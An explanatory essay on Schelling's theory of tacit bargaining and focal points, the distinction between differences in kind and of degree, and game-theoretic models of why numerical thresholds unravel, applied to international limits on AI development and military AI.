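# Differences in kind and differences of degree in tacit bargaining, and what they mean for limits on AI

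## Tacit bargaining and the claim about limits

In tacit bargaining, two or more parties reach an understanding through their actions and their expectations of each other, without open or complete negotiation. Neighbours who are not on speaking terms do it, and so do drivers in a traffic jam, rival firms and armies at war. The American economist Thomas Schelling wrote the classic account of it in the late 1950s. In the interview *Thomas Schelling* (Steelman, 2005), he said he believed that his five years in the United States government's foreign aid bureaus, working largely on negotiations, had drawn him to the subject. He shared the 2005 Nobel memorial prize in economics with the mathematician Robert Aumann.

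Schelling asked which limits rivals can agree on when they cannot negotiate openly. A limit is a line that each side refrains from crossing as long as the other side also refrains. His best-known example is the absence of poison gas from the European battlefields of the Second World War. He first gave his answer in the 1957 article *Bargaining, communication, and limited war*, which became a chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). The terms of such an agreement, he concluded, must be "qualitatively distinguishable from the alternatives and cannot simply be a matter of degree". On this view, rivals can tacitly agree to use no gas, but not to use only a little.

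The question matters for AI because developers and regulators measure most AI progress on scales, such as training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and it is hard to justify any one point on such a scale. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, contains many numerical thresholds that it describes as guesses. States may also have to find some limits without negotiating. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says that a standoff in which states threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects could arise without explicit coordination. However, the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Their presidents have since endorsed a limit based on a difference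 in kind, which is that humans stay in charge of major military decisions (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

### What enemies have in common

In chess, one player's gain is the other's loss, so the players have nothing to bargain over. Schelling thought very few real conflicts were like this. *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2005) repeats his example of two trucks loaded with dynamite that meet on a road wide enough for one. Each driver wants the other to back up, but both care much more about avoiding a collision. Schelling counted this as bargaining even if the drivers never speak, because both are better off with any arrangement than with none, but each prefers a different one.

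War contains the same mixture. An army that keeps its prisoners alive can trade them for its own captured soldiers, and it can make their comfort depend on how the enemy treats the prisoners it holds. Schelling drew parallels with civilian life in passages of *Arms and Influence* (1966) that the blog Isegoria reprinted in *A restrained war involves some degree of collaboration between adversaries* (2026). Firms may compete through advertising but not on price, candidates may attack each other's policies but not each other's private lives, and street gangs may fight with fists and stones but not with knives or guns.

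Rivals like these can agree that some limit would be better than none and still disagree about which one. A gang of large, strong boys does well under a fists-only rule, while a gang of smaller boys might prefer to allow sticks. Both may dread a fight with guns. No outsider will enforce their rule, so each gang keeps to it mainly because it expects the other to respond to a violation by retaliating or dropping all restraint.

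Schelling gave several reasons why the two sides might not simply talk. Communication between enemies is difficult once a war has begun. Either side may fear that offering to negotiate will make it look eager to settle. One side may avoid a reassuring agreement because it wants the other to keep fearing an unlimited war. The two sides may also distrust each other's promises. Under these conditions, each side has to make proposals through what it does and what it conspicuously refrains from doing, and then guess how the other has understood them.

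### Two parachutists and one map

When parties cannot communicate, they have to reach agreement by matching their expectations. Schelling illustrated this problem with a puzzle in which the parties have no conflict. Two people parachute unexpectedly into the same area. Each has the same map and knows that the other has it too. Neither knows where the other has landed, they cannot communicate, and they must meet quickly to be rescued. The map shows roads, buildings, a pond, and a river with a bridge.

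The parachutists need a meeting place that each notices and expects the other to notice. Neither can solve the problem just by predicting where the other will go, because the other's choice depends on predicting the first one's choice, and so on without end. Comparing the merits of the possible places doesn't help either, since any spot on the map will do as long as both choose it. When Schelling tried the puzzle on eight people, with a map much like the printed one, seven went to the bridge.

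A focal point is an outcome that people converge on because each expects the others to notice it. It does not have to be the best or fairest outcome, but it usually has to be unique. In one trial, the map showed many crossroads but only one house. Eleven people chose the house and so met, while four each went to a different crossroads. When the map showed one crossroads and many houses, most people went to the crossroads. A house may well be more eye-catching than a crossroads, but if there are several houses, people who decide to go to one still have to guess which one the others will choose.

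If the parachutists dislike walking, their interests conflict. Each would prefer to meet close to where he landed, and with radios they would argue about the place. Without radios, neither can propose another place, so the one who landed far from the bridge walks the longer distance because the bridge is the only place where he can count on finding his partner. Similarly, enemies may both accept a limit that heavily favours one side if it is the only line that each can expect the other to recognise.

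Which answer stands out depends on who is choosing. Schelling also asked people where they would go to meet a stranger in New York City with no prior arrangement. In the 1950s, a large share of his respondents, many of them Yale students, named the information desk at Grand Central Station. Students at New England's men's colleges met their dates there because all the trains went to that station. Schelling told Steelman that later students almost never gave that answer.

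These trials were small, and Schelling himself called his sample unscientific. They still show that people can sometimes coordinate without communicating, far more often than they would by chance, but not how well enemies can do so when the stakes are high and each side has good reason to deceive the other.

### Differences in kind, differences of degree and numbers that stand out

A difference in kind is a distinction that both sides see as a break, while a difference of degree separates two points on one scale, such as ten weapons and eleven. For a recovering alcoholic, the step from no drink to one is a difference in kind, and the step from three drinks to four is a difference of degree. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) recalled that people sometimes used the analogy of "one little drink" to argue against any use of nuclear weapons, however small.

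The break has to exist in both parties' minds, but it may correspond to very little in the physical world. By about 1960 engineers could make nuclear weapons with less explosive power than the largest conventional bombs. Yet these small weapons kept the reputation of larger nuclear weapons, which disappointed some military planners who thought they shouldn't. Schelling saw the same pattern in military aid. He thought a single company of American infantry would look like greater participation in one of Israel's wars than five billion dollars' worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

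Some points on a scale also stand out from their neighbours, and these are conspicuous numbers: zero, half, a round figure. Schelling asked forty people to claim a share of $100, knowing that a partner was doing the same and that both would get nothing if the claims came to more than $100. Thirty-six of them claimed $50. Nothing special happens at $50, and a person who claimed $49.99 would have given up one cent. Asked to write down any positive number and match what the others wrote, two-fifths of his respondents chose 1. (The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences put the share at a majority, which is more than Schelling's own count supports.)

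A natural discontinuity is a point where the consequences themselves change abruptly, whether or not anyone notices. An old bridge may carry thirteen tons and collapse under fourteen, though no sign warns the driver and fourteen is not a number anyone would pick out. Schelling told a similar story about the first years of the atomic bomb, when journalists speculated that some critical number of nuclear explosions might destroy the earth's atmosphere. Someone proposed that, if this were true and scientists could calculate the number exactly, governments should openly explode one bomb fewer than the critical number, or *n* – 1 in Schelling's notation. The next bomb would then kill everyone, including the people who dropped it, so nobody would have any further use for nuclear weapons.

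The word "openly" matters in that proposal because if each government kept its own private count, one of them might believe that there was still room for another explosion. The scheme needs a common signal, meaning a measurement that all parties see and know that the others see. A focal point depends on mutual expectation, whereas a natural discontinuity would harm even people who had never heard of it. But the discontinuity can restrain the parties only if they know roughly where it is.

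A boundary can have several of these properties or only one. Water freezes at a natural discontinuity, and everyone regards ice and water as different in kind. The freezing point is also a conspicuous number in Celsius, where it is zero, but not in Fahrenheit, where it is 32. The small nuclear bomb marks a difference in kind with no jump in destructive power. The even split of $100 is only a conspicuous number, and the unmarked bridge has a natural discontinuity that drivers cannot see.

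Schelling's claim is hard to test with limits set at zero. "No gas" is a difference in kind, but it is also the lowest point on a scale that measures gas by the ton. When a limit of "none" holds, it may hold because it marks a difference in kind or because zero is conspicuous, and the case alone cannot show which. Limits at other numbers are more informative.

A difference in kind also does not remove every argument about degree, because some cases are hard to place in one category or the other. Schelling credited the invention of salami tactics, which means advancing in steps each too small to provoke a response, to a child told not to go into the water. The child puts his feet in and explains that he is not "in" the water. The parent lets it pass, and before long is calling to him not to swim out of sight. Even the seemingly clean distinction between "in the water" and "out of the water"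 left room to argue about whether wading counted.

### Three readings of the claim

Schelling's sentence about terms that "cannot simply be a matter of degree" can be interpreted in at least three ways, each with some support in his own writing.

The strict reading is that no limit set at a point on a scale can hold. Schelling comes closest to saying this in an appendix on nuclear weapons in *The Strategy of Conflict*, where he writes that limits of the kind he is discussing have to be qualitative and discrete. The strict reading is false if rivals have ever kept to a number for years despite a real temptation to exceed it.

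On the more modest, tacit-only reading, limits need a difference in kind only when the parties reach them without full communication. This is nearer to what Schelling wrote, since his sentence concerns tacit agreements and those that come out of "partial or haphazard negotiation". He also allowed, in a passage that Isegoria reprinted, that with ample time and legal resources negotiators could have drawn a line across Korea almost anywhere. A numerical limit that rivals settled on in silence would therefore count against the tacit-only reading, but an arms treaty full of numbers does not. One difficulty is that most real cases lie between silence and full negotiation, and Schelling did not think that focal points lose their influence once people begin to talk. He told Steelman that even in overt negotiations, something has to bring the parties to a common expectation of the outcome.

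According to the conspicuousness reading, a limit only needs to stand out to both sides, and some numbers do. Even in the appendix that comes closest to the strict reading, Schelling concedes that a parallel of latitude, which is a number on a scale, can serve as a limit where no more obvious line is available. The conspicuousness reading would be weakened if rivals often kept to unremarkable numbers without talking.

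Thirty-six of forty people chose to split $100 evenly without communicating. They converged on a point on a scale, which the conspicuousness reading predicts and the tacit-only reading does not. A defender of the tacit-only reading could answer that half is different in kind from 49 per cent, because only half treats both parties alike. Schelling might well have agreed, since he counted prominence, uniqueness, simplicity and precedent among the things that make an outcome qualitatively different from its neighbours. But if any number that stands out counts as a difference in kind, the tacit-only reading adds nothing to the conspicuousness reading. And if people decide that a number stood out only after they learn that it held, no evidence could count against either reading. A fair test therefore has to class half and the round figures as conspicuous numbers before anyone looks at which limits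 survived.

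## Schelling's argument, step by step

Schelling developed his claim about limits from an account of ordinary bargaining, in which people can talk as much as they like. Suppose two business partners have to divide the profits of a project, and each would accept 30 per cent rather than see the project collapse. Any division that gives each of them between 30 and 70 per cent leaves both better off than no agreement. (The figures are only an illustration. The argument in *The Strategy of Conflict* needs some range of this kind, however wide.)

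Either partner might hold out for 55 per cent but would take 45 if necessary, and each knows this about the other. Each could do better by insisting if the other gave way, but neither has a good reason to expect the other to give way first. Thinking harder about the other's intentions helps them no more than it helped the parachutists. Schelling concluded that the bargaining can end only at a point from which neither side expects the other to retreat. The partners' interests alone do not determine that point. If both expected one partner to get 47 per cent, they would settle there, but they would settle just as readily at 46 if both expected that.

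A negotiator who wants to stand firm therefore needs a reason for stopping that the other side can also see. Schelling put this as the question "If not here, where?" The other side has no convincing answer if the negotiator is defending an even split, but will reply to a demand for 47 per cent that 46 would do just as well.

Schelling's example is a negotiator who has been demanding 60 per cent of the profits. If he drops to 50, he can hold firm, because the other side understands why he stopped there. But if he drops to 49, the other side will assume that he will keep conceding, and will wait for his next offer. The step from 50 to 49 gives up only one per cent of the profits, but it may lead him to lose much more. If he would accept 30 rather than lose the deal, he could be pushed down another nineteen points, because he has given up the one position where he could explain a refusal to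 move.

Schelling applied the same reasoning to an army in retreat. Troops who fall back to a river can expect the enemy to expect them to make a stand there. If they retreat any further, no later position creates the same expectation. The advancing army can also push the defenders back to the river without appearing to want everything beyond it.

As evidence, he pointed to the way real negotiations end. A car salesman whose "rock-bottom" price is $2,507.63 is practically asking the customer to knock off the $7.63. Committees that have argued for months over complicated formulas often settle on equal shares, or on whatever shares an earlier, unrelated negotiation produced. Convenience and fairness could also explain these habits, and Schelling admitted that his proposition would be rather mystical if it rested on these habits alone. He thought his small trials of silent coordination made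 it more solid, because they showed that people can converge on an obvious answer when they have nothing else to guide them. Half is still symmetrical and a river is still unique when people can talk, so he inferred by analogy that obvious answers keep some of their influence. The trials show that obviousness can be enough to produce agreement in silence, but not how much it affects the outcome of a conversation where fairness and bargaining strength matter too.

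### Three jobs for a difference in kind

Partners agree on a division of profits once, but enemies in a war have to keep to their limit every day, while each still has reasons to cross it. In Schelling's argument, a difference in kind serves three functions in maintaining such a limit. He moved freely between them, but a limit may perform one well and another badly.

One use of a difference in kind is to help both sides find the same line. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling imagined a commander looking at a map with a pin for every place where the enemy has dropped a bomb. If all the pins lie on one side of a river, he will see the pattern. If the enemy has drawn an irregular line on its own map and bombed only south of it, he will be puzzled. Schelling also listed several rules for gas that the belligerents might have preferred to a complete ban, such as allowing it only against soldiers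 or only for the defending side. Some of these rules might have been more even-handed, but each side would have had to guess which one the other had in mind, and he feared that a wrong first guess might spoil the chance of any limit.

A difference in kind also makes a breach an unmistakable act. Schelling said explicitly that he meant more than ease of detection. A side that has tolerated ten bombs may see the eleventh clearly but regard it as more of the same, whereas the first bomb looks like a decision. If a government ignores that first bomb, both sides know it has accepted something new, so the pressure to respond is much greater. The same logic applies to promises of restraint. A government can show that it intends to stay out of a ground war by sending no troops. If it sends some, it has no comparable way to show how many more it is prepared to send.

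Finally, a limit should have no obvious stopping place beyond it. Schelling's example was a Western army that crosses the Soviet border during a local war. Inside the border, there would be no line where both sides clearly expected the invasion to stop. If the Soviet government tolerated the crossing, it would be conceding that its territory was open to a gradually expanding war. Both sides can foresee this, and the fear of having nowhere else to stop gives each a reason to respect the border, even if that means losing the local war.

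This last step is the most open to doubt, because it assumes that people who cross a line will keep going. The American strategist Bernard Brodie suggested in *Escalation and Nuclear Option*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, that using tactical nuclear weapons might often keep a war from expanding instead of expanding it. If Brodie was right, crossing a conspicuous line may frighten both sides into stopping. In the preface to *Arms and Influence*, Schelling thanked Brodie for his forceful criticism and noted that he remained dissatisfied with the book.

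Round numbers meet some of these requirements better than others. They can help two sides find the same line. Whether a breach is unmistakable depends on how well the sides can count and whether either cares about an excess of one. The main weakness of round numbers is that they come in series, so there is another stopping place after the first. A side that exceeds a limit of 100 weapons can plausibly offer to stop at 200. That may be a comfort after the first limit has failed, but it also makes breaking the first limit less frightening. Schelling made the general point that a limit gains authority from each side's doubt that it could find another.

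### Why smaller bombs made the line harder to draw

In the late 1950s, small nuclear weapons included depth charges, rockets for air-to-air combat, and weapons that ground troops could use near their own positions. Some strategists argued that these weapons were just another kind of artillery because their effects overlapped with those of ordinary explosives. Schelling agreed that the effects overlapped but drew almost the opposite conclusion.

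Once weapons existed in nearly every size, with many means of delivery and many possible targets, governments could draw a line anywhere. Schelling argued that this would make it hard for them to justify any particular line, because the variety left no gaps where a line would seem natural. The only definition of size or target that seemed obvious to him was "no size, on any target".

If half and round figures can serve as limits, a reader may ask why one kiloton could not. Part of the answer is that explosive power has no upper end and therefore no halfway point, unlike shares of a profit, which run from zero to 100 per cent. The scale offers several round figures and at least one precedent, the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Schelling recalled that the planners who wanted small weapons exempted from the taboo had roughly that size in mind.

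A partial limit would also have to settle more than size. Schelling's list includes clean or dirty weapons, offensive or defensive use, tactical or strategic use, cities or no cities, and warning or no warning. Those five choices alone allow 32 different rules, so two people who picked at random would agree once in 32 attempts, even before they considered size or number. "None" settles all these questions at once, which gives zero an advantage over other conspicuous numbers that doesn't depend on how noticeable it is.

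### Authority that comes from expectations

If the line between nuclear and other weapons does not reflect a physical break, something else has to give it force. Schelling looked for the source of that force in other lines that people already respected without a physical basis. One was the border between Iran and the Soviet Union, where the land a hundred miles to the north is much like the land a hundred miles to the south. Another was the distinction between sending soldiers and sending equipment, which are partly interchangeable in a campaign. He later illustrated this distinction with aid to Israel. Nobody could compel people to recognise these distinctions, which he called "legalistic" rather than legal.

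In such cases, each side holds back because of how it expects the other to react, and that reaction depends on what the other believes it would be accepting if it did nothing. Schelling wrote that the authority of the limit "is in the expectations themselves". He imagined a sceptic who asks why nobody bans bows and arrows, since they also kill people. He replied that everyone expects soldiers to use bows and arrows when it suits them, but people had come to expect that governments might not use nuclear weapons even when it would suit them.

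Physical facts still matter in Schelling's account because they supply possible limits, and a limit usually has to correspond to something that makes it unique. *Arms and Influence* adds that a natural feature such as a shoreline has a diplomatic advantage. Neither side invented it, so neither has to propose it and both only have to accept it.

Governments can therefore strengthen or weaken a limit without changing the thing it limits. Schelling thought that a suspension of nuclear tests, or even a long public discussion of one, would sharpen the distinction between nuclear and other weapons, while a programme of "nuclear dynamite" for digging canals and harbours would blur it. In 1960 he set out both policies and left the choice to the reader. He argued that governments that wanted freedom to use nuclear weapons should erode the distinction in advance, so that the first use would not look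 like the end of all restraint.

By 2005 Schelling was calling the tradition of non-use an asset to be treasured, but his reasoning about how it could weaken had hardly changed. The neutron bomb was a small weapon designed to kill with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents feared that because it was mild, governments would be tempted to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, and that each use would make a larger one easier. Schelling also described a 1970s proposal to generate electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs underground. He had seen people dismiss it unanimously, without feeling any need to give a reason.

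He was less consistent about what would follow a first use. In the 1960 appendix, he wrote that the main inhibition might disappear, since the belief that nuclear weapons are different could hardly be as strong in the next war. But he didn't predict that all limits would vanish. He advised governments to pay as much attention to the precedents they set with the first bombs as to the original quarrel, just as a teacher facing a pupil with a switchblade has to forget what the argument was about and deal with the knife. In the Nobel lecture, he said the horror of another nuclear attack might instead reinforce the taboo. He acknowledged that nobody knows which would happen.

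### The prize test

Schelling proposed a way to make words such as "obvious" less subjective. Several people, working separately and with no prior arrangement, each write out a limit on the use of nuclear weapons. They may restrict size, targets, users, frequency or anything else, in as much detail as they like. They may also choose either extreme, no limits at all or no nuclear weapons at all. They win a prize if everyone writes the same limit and get nothing otherwise, however wise the individual proposals are.

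In the 1960 appendix, Schelling predicted that people who chose simple, discrete limits would find others who had written the same thing, and that people who chose anything else would find few or no matches. He repeated the exercise in a note to *Arms and Influence*, where he invited readers to try it with a friend and remarked that some lines prove to be poor candidates and that the results are usually suggestive. He gave no counts in either place.

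Schelling argued that the exercise shows that qualities such as simplicity and uniqueness have an objective meaning, because they affect whether people who are trying to match each other succeed. He did not claim that it proves which limits would be stable or carry authority in a war. The exercise is relevant only to how parties in tacit bargaining find a line, because its players all want the same outcome and nobody is tempted to cheat once the answers are written.

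Another limitation is that an answer of "no nuclear weapons" would fit both the tacit-only and the conspicuousness readings, as any limit set at zero would. A more informative version would rule out both extremes and test whether people could still match on a partial limit. If many of them wrote the same round figure, that would count against the view that silent agreement needs a difference in kind. If their answers scattered, that would count against the conspicuousness reading, at least for scales as open-ended as this one.

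### Numbers among his own examples

The strict reading, on which no limit on a scale can hold, fits badly with Schelling's own examples. When governments had to decide how much each would pay towards the United Nations Relief and Rehabilitation Administration, which helped countries devastated by the Second World War, they considered many formulas and settled on one per cent of gross national product. He called it the simplest conceivable formula and the roundest conceivable number. It was also what the United States wanted, which he thought strengthened the example about as much as it weakened it. After the war, several oil-producing countries in the Middle East settled within a few years on an even split of royalties with the oil companies. In Korea, the thirty-eighth parallel became a focus for stalemate.

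Each of these is a point on a scale, but it stands out from its neighbours, as one per cent stands out from 1.1 per cent but 1.1 does not stand out from 1.2. His usage therefore supports the conspicuousness reading much better than the strict one.

However, most of the examples are weaker evidence about limits than they appear. A contribution to a relief fund or a division of royalties is a settlement. It shows that expectations can converge on a number, which refutes the idea that people cannot agree on a point on a scale. But a limit also has to hold afterwards, when each side could gain by going slightly beyond it and may hope the other will let it pass. Among these examples, only the parallel of latitude had to do that in wartime. The numerical examples don't show how well a point on a scale holds against small violations.

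Schelling's trials also show how easily the obvious number can change. In one, two people had to divide a $25 tax bill without communicating. With no other information, $12.50 each would be the natural answer. When he included the two taxpayers' incomes, many answers shifted to $15 and $10, in proportion to income. Simple proportion was the default because no particular graduated rate was obvious, even though there is a good case that the richer person should pay a still larger share. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most respondents went back to an even split.

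This helps anyone who can choose how to describe a problem. Schelling thought that much of the skill in bargaining lies in framing the problem so that the obvious outcome is a favourable one. He thought a negotiator who fails at this can still try to obscure the obvious outcome with extra definitions and data. A government that wants to escape a limit can do the same. The dependence on description also makes the conspicuousness reading harder to test, because a number that stands out under one description may not stand out under another, so the investigator has to know which description the parties saw.

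### From a silent bargain to a written treaty

Schelling's sentence about matters of degree does not cover fully negotiated agreements, but other passages suggest that his argument applies to them to some extent. He wondered whether the two sides in the Second World War could have found any alternative to "no gas" even if they had communicated. In the appendix he wrote that tacit manoeuvre *especially* increases the need for qualitative limits, which implies that some need remains when governments negotiate openly. But he expected focal points to lose some of their force when people can talk, and he thought talking might produce different ones.

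The three jobs help show how much of the argument still applies once there is a treaty. A written text specifies where the line is, so the two sides no longer have to guess. It can even make an unremarkable figure unique. In another of Schelling's trials, the loser and the finder of $16 had to divide the money, and a mediator's suggestion was the only clear signal available. Everyone followed it, rounding it to $11 and $5. A number in a treaty works in much the same way, because it is the one figure that both governments have already accepted.

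A treaty can also create a difference in kind. If the text allows ten weapons, the eleventh is only slightly more dangerous than the tenth, but it is the first one that breaks the agreement. The breach is unmistakable only if the parties have definitions that leave little room for argument about what counts as a weapon, and inspections accurate enough to tell ten from eleven. Without them, salami tactics are as effective against a written limit as against an unwritten one. Even when the breach is clear, a treaty does not guarantee that either side will think a small excess is worth ending the whole agreement over.

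Schelling discussed a case between silence and full negotiation. During the Second World War, the belligerents followed the detailed Geneva rules on prisoners, hospitals and open cities to an extent he considered remarkable. They could not have negotiated such a code while fighting, and this one prevailed because it already existed and had no rival. Although the text was formal, he regarded compliance as a tacit understanding because each side kept to the rules as long as the other did. The rules were far more intricate than "no gas", which counts against any version of the argument in which tacit limits have to be simple. However, the rules he mentions deal mainly with categories such as prisoners and hospitals, so they don't show that a numerical limit would have lasted.

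Writing a limit down may also make it easier to abandon. Schelling noted in his Nobel lecture that tacit conventions are sometimes harder to destroy than explicit ones, because they exist in stubborn minds instead of on paper. A government can withdraw from a treaty on a stated date, but the Eisenhower administration's declaration in the 1950s that nuclear weapons had become conventional did not make them so.

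### The later wording

Schelling returned to the subject in *Arms and Influence*, using much the same examples but stating the problem more vividly: "Ten nuclears? Why not eleven or twenty or a hundred?" He also gave more weight to habit. Doing something unprecedented takes argument and soul-searching, but the second time is easier, especially if the enemy already expects it. He added that each side has to be able to enforce the limit on its own forces. A pilot can recognise a river more easily than an arbitrary line on his map, and in the heat of battle an officer can enforce a ban on a weapon more reliably than a list of forbidden targets.

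Schelling's conclusion became milder. In 1960 he argued that tacit agreements *require* terms that differ in kind, but in 1966 he argued only that such terms make the most powerful limits and the ones people are most likely to observe. A few durable numerical limits would not refute the later claim, because it is about what usually works.

Schelling's discussion of cities shows the difference. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, proposed in 1962 that both sides might spare each other's cities even in a major nuclear war. Schelling doubted that "no cities" could be a clean line, because nobody could say how large a town had to be to count as a city, how near to it a military base could lie, or how many stray missiles the other side should forgive. But he refused to conclude that destroying one city must lead to destroying all the rest. He thought governments that had lost a few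 cities would still have every reason to stop, and he urged them to look for patterns of targets or a slower pace of attack that might help them do so.

Schelling saw a dilemma in giving this advice. If officials insist that a nuclear war could stop at fifty weapons as easily as at zero, they weaken the belief that makes zero a strong limit. If they insist that no limit beyond zero can hold, they may help make that true in a war that has already passed zero. On his account, a limit gets its authority from expectations, so what people say about limits on a scale affects whether those limits can work.

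In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling also asks a question that he hardly considers in the earlier book, whether there could be a "degree war", in which each side watches how hard the other is fighting and answers a small increase with a small increase of its own. He suggests that, alternatively, any kind of warfare, once begun, might tend to grow until it reaches the next natural boundary. He does not say which is more likely. Elsewhere in the book he cites a peacetime rule that worked by degree. In 1912 Winston Churchill, then the minister in charge of the British navy, announced that Britain would keep a 60 per cent lead over Germany in dreadnoughts, the largest battleships of the day, as long as Germany kept to its declared programme. Britain set no number at which Germany had to stop, but it would build two ships for every one that Germany added to the programme.

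## Mathematical models of limits on a scale

Schelling argued mainly from examples and informal reasoning. A mathematical model can show which assumptions a conclusion depends on, though not how real governments behave. The model closest to his argument is about punishment. In *Why norms are categorical*, Hoffman, Yoeli and colleagues (2018) asked why governments punish a ruler for using chemical weapons, no matter how few people the weapons kill, when a rule against killing too many civilians would be closer to what governments care about.

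In these models, if a government would be harmed by imposing sanctions alone, it has to predict what the others will do. It can usually do so when the offence differs in kind from permitted conduct. But when the rule sets a numerical limit, a government cannot predict how the others will respond to cases close to the limit, even if everyone measures the harm almost perfectly.

### Two witnesses and a threshold

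In the model, an offender does some amount of harm, and two witnesses each measure it with a small error. Neither sees the other's measurement. Hoffman and colleagues imagine France and the United States separately estimating how many civilians the Syrian government has killed, and then deciding, without consulting each other, whether to impose sanctions. In their worked example, one witness's payoffs are:

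| | The other punishes | The other abstains |
|---|---|---|
| **Punish** | 4 | 0 |
| **Abstain** | 2 | 4 |

If both witnesses punish or both abstain, neither gains by switching alone. The amount of harm doesn't affect the payoffs and matters only as a clue to what the other witness will do.

Suppose a witness thinks the other witness will punish with probability *x*. Punishing is worth 4*x* on average, and abstaining is worth 2*x* + 4(1 – *x*), or 4 – 2*x*. Punishing is better only if *x* is above two-thirds, so a witness needs to be fairly confident that the other will punish too.

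Suppose both witnesses plan to punish whenever their own estimate is above 10,000 deaths. A witness whose estimate is exactly 10,000 thinks the other's is equally likely to be higher or lower, so it puts the chance that the other will punish at one-half. At those odds, punishing is worth 2 and abstaining is worth 3. A witness with an estimate just above 10,000 is in almost the same position, so it abstains even though it planned to punish.

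### How the threshold unravels

How far the threshold moves depends on the size of the errors. Suppose each estimate can be wrong by up to 1,000 deaths in either direction, with every error equally likely. A witness with an estimate of 10,200 sees about a 60 per cent chance that the other's estimate is above 10,000, which is still too low. The chance reaches two-thirds at an estimate of about 10,367, so neither witness will act on a lower estimate.

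But each witness can work out that the other will reason this way. The effective threshold is now 10,367, and a witness with an estimate just above that has the same doubt that one just above 10,000 had before. The threshold therefore moves to 10,734, then to 11,101, and passes 20,000 by the twenty-eighth step. Nothing stops it before the top of the scale, so the witnesses never punish.

If the required probability *p* is above one-half and the largest possible error is ε, each step has length 2ε(1 – √(2(1 – *p*))). With *p* at two-thirds, that is about 0.37ε. (A slip in the 2018 draft makes it 0.31ε. Yoeli, Dalkiran and colleagues, in *The Emergence of Categorical Norms*, a later version with experiments attached, correct the underlying probabilities.)

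Better measurement shortens the steps but does not stop them. Shorter steps could still matter in practice, because few officials reason through dozens of them. Three steps raise the threshold from 10,000 to about 11,100 if errors can reach 1,000, but only to 10,011 if errors can't exceed 10.

However, a threshold can also unravel through trial and error. Hoffman and colleagues simulated a population whose members all started with the same threshold. Members tended to adopt strategies that had done well, and occasionally tried others at random. Across 500 runs, the average threshold rose steadily until the population stopped punishing.

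Other payoffs can lower the threshold instead. If a witness gets 2 for punishing alone and 0 for abstaining while the other punishes, the required probability falls to one-third. A witness with an estimate slightly below the threshold then punishes as well, to avoid abstaining alone, and the pair end up punishing everything. The threshold is stable only if the required probability is exactly one-half.

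The argument applies to any number the witnesses choose. A threshold of 10,000 unravels as fast as one of 10,367, which is a problem for the conspicuousness reading. A round number helps the witnesses find the same line, but it doesn't make a breach unmistakable, because each may know where the line is and still doubt which side of it the other has put this particular case. Agreeing to record only "above" or "below" wouldn't remove the doubt, because a witness with an estimate of 10,050 would still know that it was close.

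Zero may be an exception. In one variation, Hoffman and colleagues assume that a fixed share of cases involve no harm. A threshold can then hold only if it is no further from zero than the largest possible measurement error, which in practice means a limit of "none". This gives zero a further advantage over other conspicuous numbers, because many cases lie exactly at zero and a large enough reading rules out a true value of zero.

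If the spread of harm is bell-shaped instead of even, exactly one threshold is possible, but the witnesses cannot choose where it lies. If *p* is two-thirds and the typical measurement error is a tenth of the typical variation in harm, the formula in Yoeli and colleagues puts the threshold about six standard deviations below average harm, so practically every case would call for punishment. In the 2018 draft's simulation of a bell-shaped case, the threshold did not last either.

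### An offence that either happened or did not

Suppose the witnesses now have to judge whether a ruler used poison gas. In an example from Hoffman and colleagues, the offence occurs in 20 per cent of cases and each witness is wrong 5 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 cases, 2,000 involve gas. One witness detects it in 1,900 of those and raises a false alarm in 400 of the other 8,000, which makes 2,300 positive readings. The other witness also has a positive reading in 1,825 of those 2,300 cases, or 79 per cent.

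That is above two-thirds, so a witness who detects gas should punish. A witness who detects nothing sees only a 6 per cent chance that the other has detected gas, and so should abstain. Neither probability is close to two-thirds, so there are no borderline cases where the rule can start to unravel.

A yes-or-no rule can still fail if the evidence is poor. Under the exact condition that Yoeli and colleagues derive, this rule would break down if the error rate doubled to 10 per cent, because the chance that the other witness agreed with a positive reading would then be only 65 per cent. It would also break down if the offence were much rarer. If only 2 per cent of cases involved gas and the error rate stayed at 5 per cent, most positive readings would be false alarms, and the chance of agreement would fall to 30 per cent.

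In this model, a difference in kind helps only if the witnesses can observe it as a difference in kind, so the evidence must also be a yes or a no. Laboratories may instead report concentrations or degrees of confidence. If borderline results are common, the governments have to settle how strong the evidence must be, which is again a threshold on a scale.

Hoffman and colleagues considered the simpler explanation that such rules exist because people find categories easier to notice, remember and talk about. They accepted that this plays some part but doubted that it could explain why categorical rules persist when the stakes are high and officials deliberate carefully. Their own explanation also predicts that people will rely on categories when they have to punish together and give more attention to amounts when they can act alone.

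### When a number can hold

A numerical threshold can survive if the witnesses measure harm without error, since each then knows what the other has seen. It can also survive if they commit beforehand to punish whenever their readings exceed a certain level. A witness with a reading just above that level might regret the commitment but could not go back on it.

The problem also disappears if a witness's payoff does not depend on what the other witness does. Someone choosing a business partner can turn down anyone whose past misconduct seems to exceed a certain level, because refusing works just as well if nobody else refuses. Hoffman and colleagues use the same reasoning to explain how the US Environmental Protection Agency can sue companies whose pollution exceeds a numerical limit, because the agency doesn't have to consider whether another enforcer will join in.

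In an intermediate case, punishing becomes more worthwhile as the harm grows but still works better when others punish too. One threshold can then hold, at the point where the required probability equals one-half. With the payoffs from one of the draft's simulations, that point is about a sixth of the way up the scale. The threshold need not be a round number or the best limit for society.

Coarse measurement can also help a threshold hold. Suppose harm comes in ten levels, and each reading is equally likely to be correct, one level too high or one level too low. Two witnesses plan to punish at level 5 and above. A witness who reads 5 thinks there is a two-thirds chance that the other also reads at least 5, while a witness who reads 4 thinks the chance is one-third. The threshold therefore holds if the probability a witness needs that the other will punish, before punishing too, is between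 one-third and two-thirds. The payoffs in the worked example put this required probability at the edge of that range.

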